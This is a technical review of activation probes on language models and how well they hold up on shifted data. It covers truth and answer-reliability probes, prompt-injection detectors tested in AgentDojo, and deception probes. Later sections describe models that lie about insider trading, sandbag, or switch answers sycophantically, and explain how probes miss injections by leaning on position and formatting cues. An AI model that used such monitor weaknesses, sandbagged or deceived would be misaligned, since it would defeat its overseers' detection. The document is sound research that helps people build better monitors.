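Researchers use probes on language models to predict whether a statement is true, whether the model's own answer is correct, or whether a document in the model's input contains an attacker's instructions. These probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model already computes. Anthropic already runs probes for hidden instructions across many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026). Nobody can label examples of every topic and task a deployed model will be used for, so its probes regularly run on shifted data.

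A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments, and each layer outputs one vector per token. Anyone who trains a probe must therefore choose which tokens to use as well as which layer. Some probes use the vector for the last token of a statement, while others average the vectors over the model's whole answer.

### Why early layers reverse on negated statements

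Poulis and colleagues found that probes fitted to 1,116 plain statements at layers 4 to 10 give reversed results on negated statements. In the middle layers, probes fitted to the same plain statements classify negated ones well. This difference does not show in the in-distribution scores, which are nearly perfect at both depths.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose a layer has one feature equal to a·t, which tracks truth whatever the wording, and another equal to b·t·n, which changes sign when the statement contains "not". In the training data n is always +1, so both features match the label perfectly. If they are equally noisy, a probe with a penalty on large weights will weight them in proportion to a and b. Its score will be

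(a² + b²n) × t

On plain statements this is (a² + b²)t, which always has the right sign. On negated statements it is (a² − b²)t, which has the wrong sign whenever b is larger than a.

Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explains about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, and the stable direction explains about 0.10. At layer 12 each explains about 0.33, and by layer 16 the stable direction explains more than the other. If these shares stand in for b² and a² respectively, a² − b² is about −0.28 at layer 7, about zero at layer 12 and positive by layer 16, which fits the reversal and the recovery.

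Both features fit the training labels equally well, so ID data give no reason to prefer either, as in the two-cue argument. A rule that breaks ties in favour of the earliest layer, like the one Bajwa and Poesio used, could pick one of the reversed layers. The formula also suggests two repairs. One is to move the probe to a layer where a is larger than b, which requires no new training data. The second is to add negated statements to the training set, which should work at any layer where the stable feature is strong enough to read, because the other feature would no longer correlate with the label.

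In this experiment, probes fail at the earlier layers, which counts against the simplest form of the first view. Probes trained on plain statements still transfer well to negated ones at layer 25 of 32, so the experiment gives no reason to avoid the later layers.

### Different tasks need different depths

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. Probes trained and tested on simple facts do well from the early or middle layers. Probes for arithmetic do well only much later, so no single early layer works for both tasks. At layer 12, a probe trained on one-step equations has an AUROC of only about 0.65 on new equations of the same kind. At layer 25, a probe with the same training reaches an average of 0.96 on statements about cities.

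Probes trained on simpler tasks transfer poorly to harder counting tasks, and changing the layer does not fix this. One task lists two cities and states how many are in a given country, and another does the same with five. The two-city version has a shortcut, since checking each city separately is enough. At layer 25, a probe trained on two cities has an AUROC of 0.57 on five, while a probe trained on five reaches 0.82. The layer therefore contains a fair amount of the relevant information, but the rule learned from the easier task does not extract it. Probes trained on simple facts also transfer poorly to the five-city task. Poulis and colleagues repeated the tests at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth and with five prompt wordings, and transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed low. The same pattern appeared in three other models from the Llama and Gemma families.

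Longer lists also make longer sentences, so length could explain part of the failure. Changing the prompt can also shift the data. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and an answer cue after it, the probe directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those learned without these additions. Probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy at some layers when tested with it.

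### Middle layers hold up best when the dataset changes

The broadest comparison of layers comes from *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, for which the researchers trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer is reliable. Their main probe is a small neural network that reads the average vector over the answer's tokens. They trained it on 1,800 examples in each of several settings:

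- In the ID setting, the training and test examples come from the same dataset.
- In the leave-one-out setting, the training examples come from nine other datasets, some with the same task and some with a different one.
- In the new-task setting, a probe tested on question answering has seen only summaries, or the reverse.

The probes are scored with the prediction-rejection ratio. Computing it involves discarding answers one by one, starting with those the probe rates least reliable, and tracking the average quality of the rest. The ratio divides the improvement over random discarding by the largest improvement possible. A perfect order scores 1, a random order 0, and a worse-than-random order below 0.

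The table gives the average ratio for six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, tested on three question-answering datasets: SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA.

| Position of the probe | ID | Leave-one-out | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 8 before | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 before | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 after | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
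| 8 after | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 12 after | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

From four layers before the middle to the end of the network, the in-distribution scores differ by only 0.04, while the new-task score rises to 0.20 and then falls to 0.05. The earliest layers do worse in every column, so their weakness under shift is unsurprising.

Finding the best row requires test scores, but the middle and last layers can be located without data. Comparing them is therefore close to strict zero-shot transfer, and the middle layer scores higher in every model except Qwen-2.5-3B. In that model, the middle layer scores 0.09 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.03 on a new task, compared with 0.22 and 0.11 for the last layer. The best position is eight layers after the middle, with scores of 0.34 and 0.20.

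That position also has Qwen's best ID score. Choosing each model's layer by its ID score would give averages of about 0.32 for leave-one-out and 0.23 for a new task, higher than any fixed position in the table. But the ID scores come from probes trained on the test datasets, so this choice would use labelled data from the target. These figures do not show whether ranking layers on the probe's own training datasets would work as well.

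The difference between layers is larger than the noise from random seeds. Over five seeds on SciQ, probes on Llama-3.1-8B's middle layer average 0.51 for leave-one-out and 0.29 on a new task, compared with 0.08 and −0.02 for probes on the last layer. The standard deviations range from 0.07 to 0.18. Linear probes fitted by gradient descent give similar results to the small network, but some other fitting methods do much worse. At the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, the new-task average is 0.26 for a linear probe fitted by gradient descent and 0.05 for one fitted by ordinary least squares.

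Even with a better layer, these probes do worse on shifted data than a method that needs no training. On three datasets with short answers, Llama's own probability for its answer scores 0.57 regardless of the shift. The middle-layer probe scores 0.63 on in-distribution data from those datasets, but at most 0.46 on shifted data.

On PubMedQA, which has longer answers, probes in the leave-one-out setting do worse than chance at all eight positions, with averages from −0.16 to −0.05 across Llama and Gemma. Part of this failure may come from the labels, which the researchers assigned using an automatic measure of factual consistency. When they used a language model to judge the test answers instead, the score of Llama's middle-layer probe rose from 0.04 to 0.32 in the same setting.

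### From one question-answering task to another

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that the failure to transfer is a property of the models, not of any particular probe. They trained linear probes to predict whether answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B were correct, using seven datasets that cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. They chose each probe's penalty strength by cross-validation on its own training data and fixed the layer at either the last one or 75% of the model's depth, so the transfer was strictly zero-shot.

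Probes trained on general-knowledge questions worked on other general-knowledge questions, but probes transferred badly between most other pairs of datasets, especially pairs that included biology or mathematics.

More varied training data did not solve the problem. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. A more complex model, which chose among 16 small networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets, even when the researchers used the test task to choose its settings. They also combined the directions of the six existing probes into a new probe, but it also did worse than one trained directly on the target task.

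Probes did much better when the training data also included the target task. A single linear probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than seven separate probes. This fits the second view, since a linear classifier on the last layer can handle all the tasks if its training data include them.

A stricter threshold can reduce the number of wrong answers a probe accepts, but only by rejecting many correct ones. The plain probes trained on the other six tasks accepted 34% of wrong answers on average and 52% of correct ones. A method designed for new tasks accepted only 9% of wrong answers, but also only 24% of correct ones.

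Azizian and colleagues found similar results at both depths. They did not test a middle layer, where *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* found the best transfer for Llama, so their results may make transfer from the best layer look worse than it is. For Qwen, 75% depth may be a fairer test, since the smaller Qwen model did best at a layer well past the middle.

### Perpendicular directions can still transfer

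Azizian and colleagues explain the failures by comparing the directions of the probes' weight vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For most pairs of tasks, the similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.5. Pairs with more similar weights transferred better (correlation 0.59).

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, object that this measure counts every direction equally, including those along which the representations hardly vary. They use a version weighted by the covariance Σ of the test data:

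w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) on them. The probes give almost the same scores, because the feature they disagree about barely varies. However, their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 100)/101, or about −0.98, which would suggest they are near opposites. Weighting the similarity by variance gives (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.98.

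This weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, it explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. The high figure is partly to be expected, because any probe that gives similar scores to a nearly perfect target-trained probe must also do well. Computing the weighted similarity requires a target-trained probe, so researchers can use it to explain a failure afterwards but not to predict one without target labels. The results still show that nearly perpendicular weights are weak evidence that two tasks share no direction.

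### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Linear probes trained on any one type did well on the other four, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie.

One of these was sycophancy. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. For the other kind, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and they labelled true statements as lies because such statements went against the user's request.

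The lowest transfer in the experiments, 0.28, came from training on this reversed dataset and testing on ordinary statements. Because the labels are reversed, a probe that learned only literal truth would score close to 0 on ordinary statements. A probe that learned only whether the model was doing what the user expected should score close to 1, since users normally expect true statements. The 0.28 result suggests that the probe learned a mixture of the two.

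When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each domain as a probe trained on that domain alone. So at least one direction at that layer works for all the domains, but training on a single domain does not find it. This is an in-distribution result, because the probe had seen examples from every domain in the test. It agrees with what Azizian and colleagues found when they included the target task in training.

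Ying and colleagues tried every fifth layer and chose layer 33 because probes there transferred best among the five types of truth. They therefore used test scores on shifted data to pick the layer. They did not use scores on the two kinds of lie, so the lies, on which the probes failed, are a fair test of a layer that already worked across several domains.

They did test other layers for sycophancy. In most of the models, transfer between sycophancy and the ordinary types of truth peaked in the middle layers and again late in the network, but it remained weak at the layer they chose for each model. In a separate comparison using four of the truth types, probes scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version, which has been further trained to act as an assistant. The best layer for ordinary truth was the same in both versions, so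 the further training lowered the score by 0.12 without any change in depth.

### When the place in the conversation gives the answer away

Kale and Vishwanath tested a probe that looks good on in-distribution data because of a flaw in how researchers usually build the data. An agent is a language model that can use tools, and it reads emails, files and web pages. A prompt injection is text in these sources that tries to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. A probe can screen what the agent reads and send suspicious items to a slower check.

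Kale and Vishwanath ran six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters in AgentDojo, a simulation of four applications, including banking and email. They trained linear probes in the usual way, using the moments just after the agent has read an injection as positive examples and all other moments in the same attacked conversations as negative ones. They chose each probe's layer using a held-out fifth of its training data and no shifted data. When several layers were nearly tied, they picked the one closest to the middle of the model.

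On test data built in the same way, the standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.99. But a classifier scored between 0.96 and 0.98 in applications seen during training without using the model's activations. It used only seven numbers about the conversation, such as how many messages it contained and how long they were. Injections arrive at predictable points and make the text longer, so position and length are spurious cues.

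To remove these cues from the test, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. The standard probes' median AUROC fell to 0.87. At the usual cut-off, they flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of "look-alikes", which are harmless notices in the same format as an injection. The AUROC of 0.87 means the probes detected something about the injection itself, but they also relied heavily on its surroundings.

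To fix this, Kale and Vishwanath added matched negatives, mainly clean twins and look-alikes, to the training data, along with more of the clean conversations and some attacks without the special formatting. They used a different linear classifier for these data, so they tested that classifier on the original data as well. The table gives medians over the six models. "Seen" means new tasks in applications from the training data, and "new" means applications absent from it.

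| Probe | AUROC against twins, seen | Twins flagged, seen (%) | Look-alikes flagged, seen (%) | AUROC against twins, new | Twins flagged, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.87 | 80 | 98 | 0.90 | 70 |
| New classifier, standard data | 0.92 | 59 | 95 | 0.91 | 39 |
| New classifier, matched negatives | 0.98 | 17 | 11 | 0.92 | 6 |

The new classifier accounts for 0.05 of the rise from 0.87 to 0.98, and the new data accounts for 0.06. The drop in false alarms on look-alikes comes almost entirely from the new data. In new applications, AUROC barely changes, but the probe flags far fewer clean twins.

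The repaired probe had trained on other clean twins, so its recovery to 0.98 is not evidence of zero-shot transfer to them. The new applications are a better test of transfer, and the benefit there is less clear. When the cut-off was set on a new application's normal traffic, the standard probe flagged a median of 87% of successful attacks on the agent, and the repaired probe flagged 74%. When the cut-off was set on the training applications, the standard probe flagged 80% and the repaired probe 82%.

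### Finding the right directions within one layer

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) kept the layer fixed and restricted the probe to some of the directions within it. They used layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had transferred best across domains in Ying and colleagues' analysis, so the choice of layer did not depend only on the probe's training data.

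They trained on role-playing scenarios in which the model either lies or tells the truth, and tested on three other datasets. In two, the model may lie about insider trading, either in a report or when someone asks it to confirm what happened. In the third, called sandbagging, it may deliberately underperform.

Yoo and Skapars computed the principal components of the role-playing representations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them, and kept the first 100. Probes trained on each target dataset using only these components had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95, so the components contained the necessary information. They then searched for a smaller set:

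1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each of the 100, fitting the probe's weights to the role-playing data every time.
3. Keep the one that most improves AUROC on labelled target examples.
4. Repeat until no addition improves AUROC by more than 0.001.

The search selected 8 to 15 components, depending on the target, and the final scores are for target examples not used in the search. The table gives the AUROC on the two harder targets. In every row, the probe's weights come from role-playing data alone.

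| Directions available to the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Chosen by a language model without target data | 0.881 | 0.662 |

A rule learned from role-playing can therefore transfer well from this layer once the directions that mislead it are removed. The probe is still trained only on in-distribution data, but the choice of which directions to remove uses shifted data, and that choice is much finer than picking one layer out of 32.

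Simple ways of finding the directions did not work reliably. The components with the largest weights in the source-trained probe transferred about as badly as the full representation. Yoo and Skapars also ranked the components by their weights in a target-trained probe, then refitted the weights on role-playing data. This worked well for the insider trading report but did worse than chance on sandbagging. A component that is useful for a target can still mislead a probe if it relates to lying differently in the training data.

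For the last row of the table, a language model read the role-playing examples at the two extremes of each component, described how they differed and rated how likely that difference was to carry over to new situations. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components with the highest rating in both runs. This closed 78% of the gap to the target-chosen set for the insider trading report, but only 25% for sandbagging.

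This partial success is consistent with the third view. The probe used no target data, but the language model supplied outside knowledge about which contrasts are general and which are specific to one scenario. That knowledge is the kind of assumption about future data that a probe needs under the third view. The evidence comes from one layer, one model and one source of training data, so it does not show whether a different layer would have made the search unnecessary.

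### Moving the probe or changing its training data

Moving a probe to another layer changes which features it can easily use, so the move can fix a failure if the misleading feature is weaker at the new layer. This happens with negation, where the result goes from reversed to correct with the same training data. Changing the training data can help even where the misleading and intended features both remain easy to read, because it changes which rule fits best.

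The amount of training data matters less than the kind of data and the layer probed. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, using four times as many training examples raised the leave-one-out score of Llama's last-layer probe from 0.17 to 0.22. Moving the probe to the middle layer, with no extra examples, raised it to 0.36. For prompt injection, adding clean twins to the standard data cut false alarms on new clean twins from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of clean examples from other points in the conversations cut them only to 45%. Clean twins work better because they break the link between position and label.

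Kale and Vishwanath also trained a classifier that counts words and pairs of words in the text the agent has just read, without using any layer of the model. Their training data cut its false alarms on look-alikes in seen applications from 81% to 4%. The formatting cue was therefore a problem with the examples, and any classifier that could detect the format was likely to learn it.

To build matched data, someone must first suspect which cue the probe relies on. Clean twins and look-alikes are easy to design once position and format are known to matter, but Azizian and colleagues' mixture of six tasks shows that variety alone may not provide the contrast needed for a seventh. Changing the layer doesn't require knowing the cue, but someone still has to know which layer to choose.

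Neither changing the layer nor changing the training data is always more effective. Kale and Vishwanath plotted AUROC against clean twins at every layer for both the standard and the repaired probes in new applications. The earliest layers transferred worst overall. The middle layer, which their rule selects, was the best for three of the six models, 0.04 below the best for two, and 0.08 below for Qwen3.5-9B, whose best layers were early ones. On Qwen3.5-9B, the repaired probe scored 0.84 in new applications and the standard probe scored 0.80, so a better layer could have helped more than the new training data. In seen applications, the same repair raised that model's score from 0.80 to 0.98.
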